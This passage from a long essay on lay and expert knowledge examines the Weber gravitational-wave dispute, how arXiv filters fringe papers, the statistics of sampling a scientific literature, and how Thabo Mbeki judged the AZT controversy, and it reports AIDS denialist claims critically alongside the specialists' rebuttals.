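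The 2026 paper also reports a test that avoids subtraction. In January 2022, 537 adults in the UK answered 30 true-or-false questions on viruses and probability, rated their confidence in each answer on a four-point scale, and completed a scale of Covid scepticism. The sceptics knew less than other people on average but were slightly less confident (correlation −0.12). Low scorers were less confident overall than high scorers, although they were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Few participants were strong sceptics and 93% had received a vaccine, so the result may not hold for committed opponents.

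This conflicts with the study by Light and colleagues, which McIntosh and colleagues list among those that rely on flawed differences between ratings and scores. But Light's main finding does not depend on such differences. Opposition to the consensus went with low test scores and, separately, with high self-ratings. The conflict may come from what the researchers asked. People can feel that they understand vaccines as an issue and still be unsure whether Zika spreads through mosquitoes. When people rate their own understanding highly, they may also be expressing a strong opinion more than a belief about what they know. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* fits this reading, because its central finding is that people with strong attitudes are confident they understand the science, whether or not they do.

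The statistical objection does not apply to the easiness and internet experiments, because they do not compare people's ratings with their own scores. They compare ratings after easy and technical texts, or after searching and not searching, so a habit of giving oneself 7 out of 10 would affect both conditions equally. There is also still evidence of general overconfidence. In the German survey *Do opinion leaders know more?* (2026), 2,022 people judged nine statements about farming, and about 70% thought they had done better than half of the population. It remains doubtful that the people who know least are the least aware of it, or that a middling amount of knowledge is the most dangerous.

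### Plausibility, questions and the relevant field

Popular understanding is still worth having. The NESS (2022), a science blog, argues in a post on Light's study that someone who grasps the basic idea of quantum computers can have a meaningful and generally accurate understanding of them. On this view, popular understanding becomes a problem when people mistake it for an expert's understanding.

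Popular understanding helps people spot implausible claims by giving them something to check those claims against. Some statements in McIntosh and colleagues' scale, such as that Covid vaccines can alter a person's DNA, conflict with basic biology, and people who leaned towards such statements did worse on the knowledge test. The link was modest, since scepticism about vaccines accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in scores, and trust in institutions probably matters too. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* cites an analysis of earlier surveys across many countries and topics, which found a small positive correlation between knowledge of science and favourable attitudes to it, although the correlation was negative for some topics. Knowing more about science therefore does not reliably make people agree with scientists.

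Popular understanding also helps people ask better questions. Suppose a doctor says that a drug halves the risk of a stroke. A patient who has read a popular book on medical statistics will ask what the risk is without the drug. If the drug cuts the risk from 20 in 100 to 10 in 100, it prevents strokes in 10 of every 100 people who take it. If it cuts the risk from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100, it prevents a stroke in only one, and the side effects may matter more. The patient could not have worked out the original risk alone, but can use the doctor's answer.

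People at this level can also often tell which kind of expert they need. If a chemist assures a town that its water contains very little of a solvent, a resident who has read about toxicology will realise that the chemist can measure the amount but may not know whether it is harmful. In the Bendectin cases, a judge with a popular grasp of epidemiology would have known that epidemiologists study whether women who took the drug had more babies with birth defects, and that a chemist comparing molecules can offer only a reason for suspicion. The judge would still not have known how much weight to give the chemist when the epidemiologists disagreed.

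### Following one expert and choosing between two

Understanding an expert's explanation is much easier than deciding whether another expert's contrary explanation is better. In 2009 a large European trial reported that screening men for prostate cancer with a blood test reduced deaths from the disease, while a large American trial found no reduction. A man who had read a popular account of cancer screening could have understood a urologist who recommended the test because it catches tumours early. He could also have understood one who advised against it because many of those tumours would never have harmed him. Both explanations fit everything he had read, and each urologist could cite a major trial.

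The specialists' argument depended partly on the fact that many men in the American trial's comparison group had taken the test anyway, which made it harder for the trial to detect any benefit from screening. A short popular account may well omit this detail, and a reader who hears about it still has to judge how much it matters. The reader is also likely to favour the urologist who explains things more simply, especially if that urologist's advice fits what the reader already thinks, though neither is evidence that the urologist is right.

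A reader with a popular understanding can sometimes choose between experts, mainly when one contradicts settled science or makes a general mistake such as ignoring a base rate. But specialists arguing in good faith rarely make errors that an outsider can see. Readers who want to know what the popular accounts left out usually turn next to the research papers.

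## Primary source knowledge: why reading the papers is not enough

Primary source knowledge comes from reading a field's research papers without spending time among the people who write them. *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* (Collins, Ginsparg and Reyes-Galindo, 2017) describes it as something any citizen can acquire by reading diligently. In 1999 Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, in effect recommended it to members of parliament by urging them to look up the literature on the AIDS drug AZT on the internet.

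Primary source knowledge looks much more like expertise than popular understanding does. After a few months, a determined reader can use the field's vocabulary correctly, cite the main studies and explain the graphs. The reader may even know some papers that specialists never found time to read. In *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, Collins quotes a physicist who had a folder of about 800 downloaded papers still to read.

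Papers are also easier to follow than outsiders expect. Weinel (2009), in *Thabo Mbeki, HIV/AIDS and bogus scientific controversies*, thinks even a beginner can sometimes get a rough but sufficient idea of a paper from its abstract. He objects to relying on papers because a reader who understands them still doesn't know which ones to believe.

### The argument from missing immersion

The argument that Collins, Weinel and their colleagues make comes down to four statements:

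1. To judge a claim from the literature, a person must know which papers to read and how much weight each one deserves.
2. Specialists settle that weight largely by talking to one another.
3. Their papers do not record it.
4. A person who only reads the papers therefore does not know it.

Weinel writes that publishing a result is only the first hurdle. Scientists must then get their colleagues to read and believe it, and those colleagues make up their minds at conferences, workshops and other meetings. They also consider the prestige of the laboratory, the standing of the co-authors and the methods that the field normally uses. An outsider can see the names on a paper but doesn't know how the field regards them. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, count emails and texts as part of these discussions only if the writers have already got to know one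 another face to face.

Weinel had this problem himself. As a student in Leipzig, he learned the sociology of science mainly from the few books on it in the university library, and he came across Collins and Evans's 2002 paper on the internet. When he moved to Cardiff in 2005 to work on their approach, Collins surprised him by warning that it might have no future, because influential scholars had attacked it as technocratic and anti-democratic. Weinel later saw the irony of having read the published debate without an insider's feel for it.

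### Whether a reader needs to know each paper's weight

Sometimes a careful reader can judge a paper without knowing what anyone else thinks of it. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* that started a public scare about autism and the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. According to Collins and colleagues, it contained no evidence that the vaccine caused autism. The reported result came from a tiny sample and concerned only a possible link between autism and measles virus in the gut. Anyone who read the paper closely could have noticed this, but most journalists did not. Someone with primary source knowledge would have been better placed to judge the claim than someone who relied on the newspapers.

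A reader who understands every word of a coherent paper may still have picked the wrong paper. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) describes an extreme example, a language model that drew its answers from ten papers on viXra, a server that hosts a good deal of fringe physics. Asked whether physicists had detected gravitational waves, the model answered fluently that they had recorded real signals, but that these might not be ripples in space-time. A domain expert and an ordinary version of ChatGPT both gave the standard answer. A person who had read only those ten papers could make the same mistake while sounding just as well informed.

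### Where physicists settled the Weber dispute

Much of the evidence that specialists decide whom to believe by talking to one another comes from Collins's study of the dispute over Joseph Weber's detectors. The physicists needed a working detector to find gravitational waves, but they needed known waves to test whether a detector worked. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress and concluded that the physicists had to break it with considerations outside the experiments, such as reputation.

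Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, disagrees. According to *Scientific Promise* (2026), he drew up a list of strategies that experimenters can use to escape such circles. Franklin (2010) explains in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* that Weber's critics used several of them. They fed sound pulses of known energy into their detectors and picked them up, whereas Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses. They exchanged data and computer programs to check one another's results. They also applied Weber's method to their data and still found no waves. Weber had admitted to a programming error that created false signals, and he had reported matching signals from two detectors whose recordings were four hours apart.

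A test pulse can't show that a detector works unless a real wave would affect the detector in a similar way. Weber argued that real waves might produce longer pulses, or might release energy already stored in his aluminium bars. Ronald Drever's group looked for both effects and found neither. By 1975, physicists therefore had strong technical reasons to reject Weber's claim, and they had published many of them. Talk and reputation may have influenced how quickly they agreed, but a diligent reader could have learned from the journals why they rejected the claim.

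It was much harder to learn from the journals what physicists thought of Weber's later work. He had been accused of adjusting his threshold, the level above which a signal counts, until he got the result he wanted. In 1976 he and his collaborators answered by publishing results for a range of thresholds, and the signal appeared at all of them. In a letter to *Nature* in 1977, Weber listed his precautions against bias, which included taking no direct part in processing the data since 1972. Collins found that other physicists had cited each of these papers only once. Franklin, searching a few years later, found seven citations by 1981, none of them very positive. Nobody answered the new argument about thresholds, because physicists no longer believed Weber.

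Someone who read only the 1976 paper would have found a careful defence and no rebuttal. A reader who looked further would have found a 1978 review of the field by Anthony Tyson and R. P. Giffard, which concluded that Weber had misinterpreted his signals. In the same year two other physicists, Kafka and Schnupp, reported on an experiment that they had made as similar to Weber's as possible. They found nothing with either method of analysis, and remarked that it had long been obvious that Weber's pulses did not exist. The literature therefore showed that physicists had rejected Weber's claim, but not why his new defence had failed to change their minds.

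Even whether physicists replied to a paper in print could mislead a reader. Collins (1999), in *Tantalus and the Aliens*, found that physicists ignored some of Weber's later papers in print and argued with him at conferences instead, which is normal as a dispute matures. Between about 1985 and 1995, however, prominent scientists attacked his papers in leading journals, partly because they worried about funding for LIGO, a very expensive American project to detect gravitational waves with lasers, and feared that members of Congress would get the wrong impression. A reader who took published replies as a sign of respect would have wrongly concluded that physicists were taking Weber seriously again.

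These attacks also weaken the argument that reading the papers is not enough. The physicists published their rejection when the opinion of outsiders began to matter to them. A minister or a juror often meets a scientific dispute at about that stage, when specialists have already had a reason to publish their verdict.

In 1996, Joseph Weber and a co-author published a paper reporting a match between pulses from his gravitational-wave detector and bursts of gamma rays from space. The discovery would have deserved a Nobel Prize if it had been real. A few years later, Harry Collins asked around the field and could find no one who had read the paper. A *Physics Today* review of Collins's 2014 book *Are We All Scientific Experts Now?* repeats his point that anyone can now find Weber's papers online, but only members of the scientific community can put them in context.

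Learning that Weber had lost his reputation would not have been enough for an outsider either. In 1984 he claimed that a crystal small enough to hold in the hand could detect neutrinos, particles so hard to detect that other physicists were using a 100,000-gallon tank of cleaning fluid to catch them. Hardly anyone still believed him about gravitational waves, but several theorists published objections to the new claim, and two physicists built an experiment to test it. They published a negative result in 1992.

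### How physicists dismissed a fringe paper

Collins was able to study this kind of rejection in late 2010, when a physicist he calls John Clapham sent him a paper from the journal *Progress in Physics*. Clapham argued that LIGO could never work, because its laser beams travel through a vacuum and gravitational waves would affect the light only in a material such as glass. He worked in the physics department of an established university. A gravitational-wave physicist told Collins that the paper was professionally done and that its author knew how to write a paper.

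Collins emailed the paper to twelve scientists in the field and asked them to treat it as if a colleague had sent it. Ten replied. None had heard of the paper, two knew the journal and one knew of the author. Nobody intended to study it, and only two would have asked for anyone else's opinion. From their answers and his own knowledge of the field, Collins listed the signs they had used and asked whether an outsider could use them too.

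| Sign | Could an outsider use it, in Collins's view? |
|---|---|
| Training had directed their attention to other work | No |
| Something about the style seemed wrong | No |
| They had never heard of the journal, the author or similar papers | No, because outsiders don't know what they ought to have heard of |
| The author had achieved little in science | Only with a sense of what a normal record looks like |
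| The author and the journal mostly cited themselves and a small circle | Perhaps, but there is no clear cut-off |
| The paper attacked relativity, an argument long out of date | Collins could, but someone with less experience could not |

Only one of the ten, a senior theorist, said he could dismiss the paper on purely technical grounds, because he had once done calculations that contradicted it. Most of the others relied on signs like those in the table. They knew this was risky, and one mentioned the danger of "missing an unknown Einstein". They turned out to be right about this paper, since LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015 using laser beams in a vacuum.

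Collins and Thorne seem to go too far in calling nearly all of these signs tacit, because an outsider could have found some of them in an afternoon. Several of the physicists looked Clapham up on the internet. One skimmed the journal's website and found that the same few authors wrote much of each issue and that the editors often appeared among the referees. The journal had also published a declaration accusing mainstream editors of censorship.

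It is less certain that the outsider would have known what to make of it. Collins admits that he cites himself about as often as Clapham does. He also showed a draft of his study to a very experienced physicist from another field, who searched for Clapham online and saw "no obvious red flags". However, Collins did not ask any ordinary outsiders to judge the paper. He used himself as the test case, reasoning that if he couldn't use a sign after decades among the physicists, other people couldn't either. This is plausible for the feel of a paper's style, but Collins didn't know before he began that these signs mattered, and someone with a list of them might do better. Collins himself suggests that teaching non-experts the criteria would help.

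### Whether outsiders can recognise fringe papers

arXiv, the server on which most physicists post their papers, has to sort out fringe submissions every day. Reyes-Galindo (2016), in *Automating the Horae*, describes how it does so with a small staff and unpaid moderators from each field. Software first compares a paper's technical words with those of existing research communities. It then ignores the technical content and examines how often the author uses the most common words, because these habits also help to identify members of a scientific community. Moderators look at the papers that the software flags, and the rest normally go online without further review.

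The moderators seldom read a paper in full either. They look for names they know, titles on current topics, the field's usual methods and appropriate references. One said they had developed a sort of neural network for spotting bad papers. Another had rejected no more than about five papers in ten years. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, told Reyes-Galindo that he defined the community as "our friends and the friends of our friends".

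Ginsparg checked the software against the moderators' decisions on 55,667 physics submissions from July 2014 to July 2015. The software had flagged 88% of the 537 submissions (about 1% of the total) that moderators rejected, and 91% of a further 302 that they moved to "general physics", a low-status category. Both percentages exclude papers that the software could not process, such as very short ones. They probably also overstate the share of poor papers that the software catches. Moderators mostly see flagged papers, so a poor paper that the software missed would usually have gone online without being counted as a miss.

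Even so, a program with no understanding of physics can apparently identify many of the papers that physicists would turn away. It would have flagged Clapham's. But Ginsparg also tested it on papers that his co-authors had chosen because specialists no longer took them seriously, and it classed Weber's 1996 paper as normal. It also classed as normal a 1989 paper in which Weber's group and an Italian one reported signals from an exploding star. To produce those signals, the star would have had to convert 2,400 times the mass of the sun entirely into gravitational waves. Weber had belonged to the physics community for decades and still wrote like a member of it, which is presumably why a program built to detect outsiders' writing missed him.

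Some physicists cannot recognise such papers either. As a student, Reyes-Galindo helped to write a paper that relied on a 1978 article by R. T. Beyer about the pressure of sound waves. His senior co-author, who had published in acoustics, approved the reference because the article had appeared in a highly ranked journal and other researchers often cited it. A referee replied that the article dealt with a "silly polemic" from the 1970s and recommended other sources. The software passed Beyer's article too. Collins and colleagues admit that this is only one referee's opinion, but someone writing a paper in a neighbouring area should have been much better placed than a member of the public to know about the quarrel.

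Citation counts do not solve the problem. Collins and colleagues looked up several discredited or neglected papers on Google Scholar in August 2015.

| Paper | Its standing among specialists | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Weber and Radak (1996), gamma-ray bursts | Ignored | 8, of which 3 were by Collins and 1 by Weber's wife |
| Aglietta and colleagues (1989), exploding star | Not believed | 67 |
| Beyer (1978), sound pressure | Part of a pointless quarrel, according to one referee | 93 |
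| Wakefield and colleagues (1998), MMR | Retracted | 2,142 |

The worst paper has by far the most citations, partly because it became notorious. A lack of citations proves little either, since about 40% of papers in science and engineering have none after five years. It is more revealing when the paper makes a spectacular claim. In 2008 some of the Italian physicists reanalysed the signals from the exploding star and again reported a match. By 2015 the only citation that Collins and colleagues could find in a specialist database was a footnote in a doctoral thesis. If physicists had believed the result, hundreds would have cited it. An outsider can reason this way without knowing anyone in the field.

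The software test also understates what a person can do. Collins and colleagues treat the program as a generous stand-in for a non-expert, but it assesses only the text it is given. A person could check when the dispute took place, look for a later review or write to a specialist. The test therefore shows that a paper's text may not reveal its standing, but not that outsiders cannot find it out.

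### Fifty papers from six thousand

Outsiders often see only the papers that someone else has chosen for them. For example, if a field had produced 6,000 papers on whether a drug is safe, an advocate could give a minister 50 real papers in which researchers conclude that it is dangerous, and quote them all accurately.

If 1% of the papers in the field dissent from the view that the drug is safe, there are 60 dissenting papers, and the advocate can collect 50 of them. If 40% dissent, there are 2,400, and the advocate can still collect 50. The minister would see 50 dissenting papers in either case, so they are no evidence of which is true. By reading them more carefully, the minister would learn more about the dissenters' reasons, but not how many of their colleagues agree with them.

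If a share *p* of papers dissent, the chance that 50 papers picked at random include no dissenting paper is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, and the chance that they include exactly one is 50*p*(1 − *p*)⁴⁹. When *p* is 1%, these chances are about 60.5% and 30.6%, so the chance of at most one is about 91%.

| Share of papers that dissent | Dissenting papers in the field | Average number in a random 50 | Chance of at most one in a random 50 |
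|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 0.5 | 91% |
| 5% | 300 | 2.5 | 28% |
| 10% | 600 | 5 | 3% |
| 40% | 2,400 | 20 | Less than one in a billion |

If a minister's adviser drew 50 papers at random and found one that dissented, the minister could rule out an even split among the papers. The sample is too small to distinguish 1% dissent from 5% with much confidence, but few policy decisions would depend on that difference.

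The calculation gives every paper equal weight, but specialists do not. One determined author can write many papers. Clapham had posted more than 50 on arXiv, enough to fill the advocate's pile alone. Counting authors or research groups as well as papers would reveal this.

Old disputes can also distort the count. Suppose 1,000 of the 6,000 papers come from a period of real disagreement and 400 of those dissent, while only 20 of the 5,000 published since then do. Overall, 7% of the papers dissent, and a random 50 would contain three or four dissenting papers on average. Among the later papers the share is 0.4%, and a random 50 would usually contain none. Physicists describe claims like Weber's as past their "sell-by date", and an outsider can estimate that date by sorting the papers by year.

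The advocate need not be dishonest, since someone who searches online for a drug's dangers will collect much the same papers. But *Selective and deceptive citation in the construction of dueling consensuses* describes how people also use citations deliberately to make a minority look like a rival consensus. It recommends that publishers attach prominent warnings to papers that people often misuse, and that scientists write abstracts that are harder to misquote, because some lay readers can see only the abstract.

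### Detecting agreement from the literature

Researchers have studied real literatures with more elaborate versions of random sampling, and their work is the strongest objection to the argument from missing immersion. In 2004 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes examined the abstracts of 928 papers on global climate change published between 1993 and 2003. About three-quarters accepted, explicitly or implicitly, that human activity was warming the climate. The rest dealt with methods or past climates and took no position. None of the 928 rejected human-caused warming. If 1% of the papers with a position had dissented, the chance of finding none among roughly 700 would have been about one in a thousand. Oreskes could show that climate scientists agreed without attending their conferences.

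The sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman studied how scientific consensus forms without needing to read the abstracts. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), they analysed which papers cite which others. When scientists disagree, their papers tend to form clusters that cite mainly their own side, and as agreement grows these divisions matter less to the network as a whole. In *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012), they described a cyclical pattern in 1950s research on smoking, which kept returning to old questions. They found a flat pattern in research on vaccines and autism, because scientists were responding to irrelevant criticism from outside.

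Critics objected that the method does not distinguish citations that support a paper from those that attack it, which matters for a paper like Wakefield's. Shwed and Bearman replied that sorting citations this way would require expert judgement, which their method was meant to avoid. The reply defends the method's purpose, but it doesn't show that hostile citations never distort the result. The vaccine case is some reassurance, because the noisy public dispute did not show up as a scientific one.

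In medicine, researchers also write systematic reviews, which collect all the studies on a question using published rules. A good review states which databases and search terms the reviewers used, what kinds of study they accepted and how likely each study is to be biased. Here specialists do record how much weight a paper deserves and give their reasons, so a reader can look up why a particular trial counted for little.

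The argument wrongly generalizes from single papers to the whole literature. Weber's 1976 paper did not mention that hardly anyone believed him, but a review two years later made this clear. Readers who study only the papers they happen to find do lack the knowledge that Collins and Weinel describe, but those who read papers from across the field, check the dates and find the reviews can often learn whether the specialists agree.

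This reader still needs to know which papers belong to the field. If the minister's adviser added 300 dissenting papers from fringe journals to the invented drug literature, the share of dissent would rise from 1% to nearly 6%. The chance of finding at most one dissenting paper in a random sample of 50 would fall from 91% to about 21%. Deciding what to leave out requires some of the judgement that Clapham's readers used. Using a respected database settles much of that decision, but the outsider then has to know which databases specialists respect.

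Counting also requires enough papers to count. Systematic reviews and citation networks work well for smoking or climate change, on which scientists have published thousands of papers. There may be only six on a new drug, and a court may care about one rare side effect that two of them mention. Even in a large field, counting can show that specialists reject a claim without showing why the latest defence of it didn't persuade them. Weber's 1996 paper received no rebuttal or review and almost no citations, and Collins learned what physicists thought of it by asking them.

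## Thabo Mbeki and AZT: what was read and how it was judged

On 28 October 1999 Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president since June, told the upper house of parliament that the drug AZT might be dangerous to health. Doctors and campaigners wanted the public health service to give it to pregnant women with HIV to protect their babies from infection. Mbeki's doubts came from reading, and he urged the members to look up the literature on the Internet. Weinel made this the central case of his thesis because Mbeki was judging the state of a scientific field almost entirely from documents.

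### AZT and the trials

A chemist made AZT, also called zidovudine, in 1964 as a possible cancer drug. According to *Duesberg, Mbeki and AZT* (de Saille, 2017), US regulators approved it for AIDS in 1987 after a single placebo-controlled trial. Some patients in that trial needed transfusions because of severe bone marrow damage. The later Concorde trial followed 1,749 adults with few or no symptoms for three years and found that 1,000 mg a day did not slow their disease. Anyone looking for criticism of AZT could therefore find it from respectable scientists. But these results came from adults on high doses, often for years. Researchers ran separate trials to find out whether a few weeks of AZT could protect a baby.

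HIV can pass from mother to child late in pregnancy, during birth or through breast milk. Without treatment, 15% to 35% of babies born to infected mothers acquire it. Researchers put the South African figure at 25% or more, because most mothers there breastfeed. In the late 1990s an estimated 60,000 to 70,000 South African children acquired HIV each year, the great majority from their mothers.

American and French researchers reported the first success in *Reduction of maternal-infant transmission of human immunodeficiency virus type 1* (1994). Women took AZT five times a day, starting between the 14th and 34th weeks of pregnancy, and by drip during labour. Their babies had AZT syrup for six weeks. The treatment cut transmission by two-thirds, but it cost about $800 per patient, according to Treatment Action Group's *CDC/Thai Vertical Transmission Results Silence Critics*. It also did not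 suit South Africa. One scientist there told Weinel that most mothers first came to a clinic at about 28 weeks and a fair number came only to give birth.

In February 1998 researchers in Thailand announced that a much simpler course also worked. Women took tablets twice a day from the 36th week and every three hours in labour, and the babies received no AZT. *Short-Course Zidovudine for Perinatal HIV-1 Transmission in Bangkok, Thailand* (1999) describes the course as safe and well tolerated. The Thai mothers did not breastfeed, so it was uncertain how well the course would work in South Africa. Two West African trials that allowed breastfeeding then found smaller reductions in transmission, of 37% and 38%.

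| Trial | Babies infected, AZT | Babies infected, placebo | Reduction reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and France, long course | 8.3% | 25.5% | 67.5% |
| Thailand, short course, no breastfeeding | 9.4% | 18.9% | 50% |
| West Africa, short course, breastfeeding (one of the two trials) | 18.0% | 27.5% | 38% |

The trials were not large, and the Thai researchers' margin of error ran from a 15% reduction in transmission to a 71% one, but every trial found a reduction. In mid-1999 a trial in Uganda found that a cheaper option, one dose of the drug nevirapine for the mother in labour and one for the newborn, cut transmission by 47% compared with a very short course of AZT.

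South Africa's dispute over AZT was at first about money. After the Thai result, the province of Gauteng prepared pilot projects in five hospitals, but on 2 October 1998 the national and provincial health ministers declined to fund them. They said the country could not afford it. For the next year the government's critics argued over costs, and the government did not publicly question the drug's safety.

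### Two separate doubts

Mbeki is now associated mainly with doubts about whether HIV causes AIDS, but his government first raised those doubts in public in late February 2000, four months after the speech about AZT. Doubts about the drug's safety need a different answer. Everyone agreed that AZT had side effects, so its use in pregnancy depended on weighing them against the infections it prevented. A person could accept everything scientists said about HIV and still think the drug too risky. Doubting that HIV causes AIDS meant rejecting a conclusion that nearly all specialists had held since the 1980s.

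The literature that Mbeki read combined doubts about AZT's safety with doubts that HIV causes AIDS. Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, had argued since 1987 that HIV does not cause AIDS. He later blamed the disease on recreational drugs and AZT. If he had been right, AZT would have protected nobody, and even a minor side effect would have been reason enough to withhold it.

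### What Mbeki read before the speech

In March 1999 a Johannesburg newspaper, *The Citizen*, printed an article by Anthony Brink, a barrister with no medical training, who called AZT "a medicine from hell". Desmond Martin, president of the Southern African HIV/AIDS Clinicians Society, replied that it was "a medicine from heaven". According to Nattrass (2005), in *AIDS Policy in Post-Apartheid South Africa*, Martin agreed that AZT's toxicity was a real problem that doctors had to watch, but pointed out that the drug cut transmission to babies by 67%. Mbeki probably read the exchange in late April or early May. He told the journalist Allister Sparks that it had alerted him to the disagreement.

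Mbeki also said Brink had sent it to him. James Myburgh, another journalist, found evidence that it came instead from Zigi Visser, a promoter of a supposed AIDS cure called Virodene. Mbeki and other ministers had backed Virodene in 1997 against the Medicines Control Council, which decides whether medicines are safe and effective in South Africa. The council found no good evidence for the drug, and the government later replaced most of the council's experienced leaders.

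By August 1999 Mbeki had a set of papers by Duesberg and his co-authors, which one scientist Weinel interviewed called the "Duesberg Dossier". Mbeki asked several South African HIV specialists to read the papers and advise him. They told him what was uncertain about HIV and AIDS and why doctors had to act anyway. According to Weinel's interviewee, Mbeki soon ended the contact because the advice was so critical of the papers. A second person who knew of the meeting confirmed this account. Mbeki therefore had access to people who could have told him how specialists regarded Duesberg.

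Harvey Bialy, Duesberg's biographer and ally, says that a 1998 paper by Duesberg and David Rasnick in the journal *Genetica* greatly impressed Mbeki. The journal printed a point-by-point refutation directly after it. Nattrass infers that Mbeki either did not know of the refutation or dismissed it as the work of a corrupt establishment.

A few days before the speech, Mbeki received a long review of research on AZT by the Perth Group, Australian AIDS sceptics led by Eleni Papadopulos-Eleopulos. AZT can act on the virus only after the body's cells have added three phosphate groups to the drug. The Perth Group argued that cells did not do this to any useful extent, so patients suffered the drug's toxic effects for no benefit. The review appeared in the November issue of *Current Medical Research and Opinion*.

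In *Address of President Mbeki, at the National Council of Provinces* (1999), Mbeki said that people were suing over AZT in South Africa, Britain and the United States, which Weinel says was apparently wrong. He also said that a "large volume of scientific literature" alleged that the drug was toxic. He named no paper, and asked the health minister to find out where the truth lay. Weinel objects to Mbeki announcing a scientific dispute before any specialist had told him there was one, not to a president asking for a drug's safety to be looked at again. The Mail & Guardian reported that AZT's manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, replied that Mbeki had been "misinformed" and that South Africa's own regulator had approved the drug.

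### The inquiries after the speech

The health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, explained the government's position to parliament on 16 November. She assumed that 25 babies in every 100 would acquire HIV without treatment and that AZT would prevent 37% of those infections. She calculated that AZT would protect eight babies in 100 (37% of 25 is about nine) and asked whether this justified exposing the other 75, who would not have been infected anyway, to a toxic drug. She cited tumours in baby mice whose mothers had received AZT, and noted that researchers had followed treated children for only five years.

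Her way of counting was legitimate. A 37% reduction sounds larger than nine babies in 100, and a minister should know both figures. But HIV killed most infected children within a few years. For AZT to do more harm than good, it would have had to harm more than nine babies in 100 about as badly as HIV did, and nothing in the trials suggested that.

The Medicines Control Council reached the same view, though the government had replaced its leaders and observers had expected it to be more sympathetic to the government. In November it told the minister in an interim report that the drug's benefits far outweighed the known risks. She rejected a further version, saying it did not deal properly with side effects. She received the final report in February 2000 and did not publish it, but it reportedly found broad agreement on the drug's safety.

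Meanwhile Mbeki was corresponding with Michael Cherry, a zoologist who wrote for the journal *Nature*. On 20 January 2000 Cherry quoted Malegapuru Makgoba, an immunologist and head of South Africa's Medical Research Council, as saying that he had read nothing to suggest that doctors should not provide AZT. Mbeki sent both men documents and challenged Cherry to assess the Perth Group's review. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Cherry could prove it.

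Cherry asked a pharmacologist, Gary Maartens, and a virologist, Carolyn Williamson, to help him. They pointed out that researchers did the early studies of AZT before they could accurately measure how much virus a patient carried. Two recent studies, which the review did not mention, had found that this amount fell when patients took AZT alone. Mbeki did not answer but passed their assessment to the Perth Group, which wrote a rebuttal. Each side then replied once more.

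Cherry noted that scientists whom the Perth Group cited on AZT's toxicity had themselves concluded that doctors should still use it to protect babies. Papadopulos-Eleopulos answered that the scientists had to say so to get published. Nattrass doubts that anyone without medical training could have made sense of the argument. She thinks most people in that position have to decide whom to trust.

In January Mbeki also telephoned and faxed questions to Rasnick, according to POZ's *An International Incident*. This caused an international outcry when it became public in March. The health minister then announced a panel of experts to settle whether HIV caused AIDS and whether antiretrovirals (drugs that act against HIV, such as AZT) were safe and useful. The Presidential AIDS Advisory Panel met in May and July 2000.

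A leading South African scientist told Weinel that about 16 of the 33 members of Mbeki's AIDS advisory panel were dissidents, who denied that HIV causes AIDS or that AIDS drugs worked. These 16 were more or less all the dissidents there were, while the other members were a tiny sample of the world's AIDS researchers. In July 2000, more than 5,000 scientists signed the Durban Declaration, which affirmed that HIV causes AIDS. Even if they had been the entire mainstream, the 16 dissidents would have been about 0.3% of the total, and a panel of 33 chosen in proportion would usually have included none.

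The panel's report appeared in March 2001 with two sets of recommendations. The dissidents wanted to suspend HIV testing and argued that AIDS would vanish if doctors stopped testing for HIV and stopped prescribing antiretroviral drugs. The other members wanted public hospitals to provide AZT. Weinel argues that the panel could not have agreed, because the two sides had disagreed since the 1980s. Nattrass says the panel allowed Mbeki and his minister to present AIDS science as deeply contested.

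By then AZT was no longer at issue. In August 2000 the government chose nevirapine instead and promised to test it at 18 sites. In October Mbeki withdrew from the public debate about AIDS, but his government resisted a national programme until it lost in the Constitutional Court in July 2002.

### How Weinel rates Mbeki's knowledge

Weinel concludes that Mbeki had primary source knowledge of AZT "at best". He looked for any training or contact that could have given Mbeki specialists' tacit knowledge. Mbeki had a master's degree in economics from the University of Sussex and had studied Marxism-Leninism in Moscow. While researchers were developing the first antiretroviral drugs, he was in exile and then helping to negotiate the end of apartheid. Mbeki told the advisory panel in May 2000 that he had worked through the documents with dictionaries around him and had telephoned the health minister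 to ask what words meant. She had medical degrees, but Weinel thinks she only helped him here in the way a dictionary would.

The words "at best" are fair, because little of the material traced to Mbeki was original research. Brink's article was a newspaper polemic, and the Perth Group's review reported no new findings.

Mbeki used technical language on at least one occasion. In the United States in May 2000, he explained that AZT works only if the body adds phosphate to it, and said that scientists did not agree on whether this happened. A *Washington Post* reporter was impressed. Weinel likens the remark to the beer mat about holograms, because Mbeki was repeating a claim from the Perth Group's review and had not shown that he could apply it to a new case. One remark to an audience gave him little chance to show this, and Weinel accepts that he cannot completely rule out that Mbeki understood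 more than he displayed. But almost none of the reasons Mbeki gave in public for taking the critics seriously were technical.

### Mbeki's reasons and the scientists' judgements

Weinel collected these reasons from Mbeki's speeches, letters and interviews and compared them with what scientists said about the same matters.

| What impressed Mbeki | What scientists made of it |
|---|---|
| The "huge volume" of literature against AZT | Makgoba received about 1,500 pages from Mbeki and called them rubbish, with no data and with material taken out of context. Cherry searched for articles on AZT and found 6,472. |
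| The length of the Perth Group's review and its "millions of references" | Cherry noticed that it contained no original research and ignored almost everything from the previous five years. |
| The "very senior" journal that published it | Cherry had never heard of the journal, and other journals rarely cited it. |
| The critics' credentials, including Nobel prizes and membership of national academies | The psychologist Seth Kalichman replied that Duesberg and the Nobel laureate Kary Mullis had done important work, but no research on AIDS. |
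| The critics' treatment as heretics, after scientists closed the debate in 1984 | One researcher heard Duesberg speak at an American university in 1988, and had to answer the question "Does HIV cause AIDS?" for a class. |

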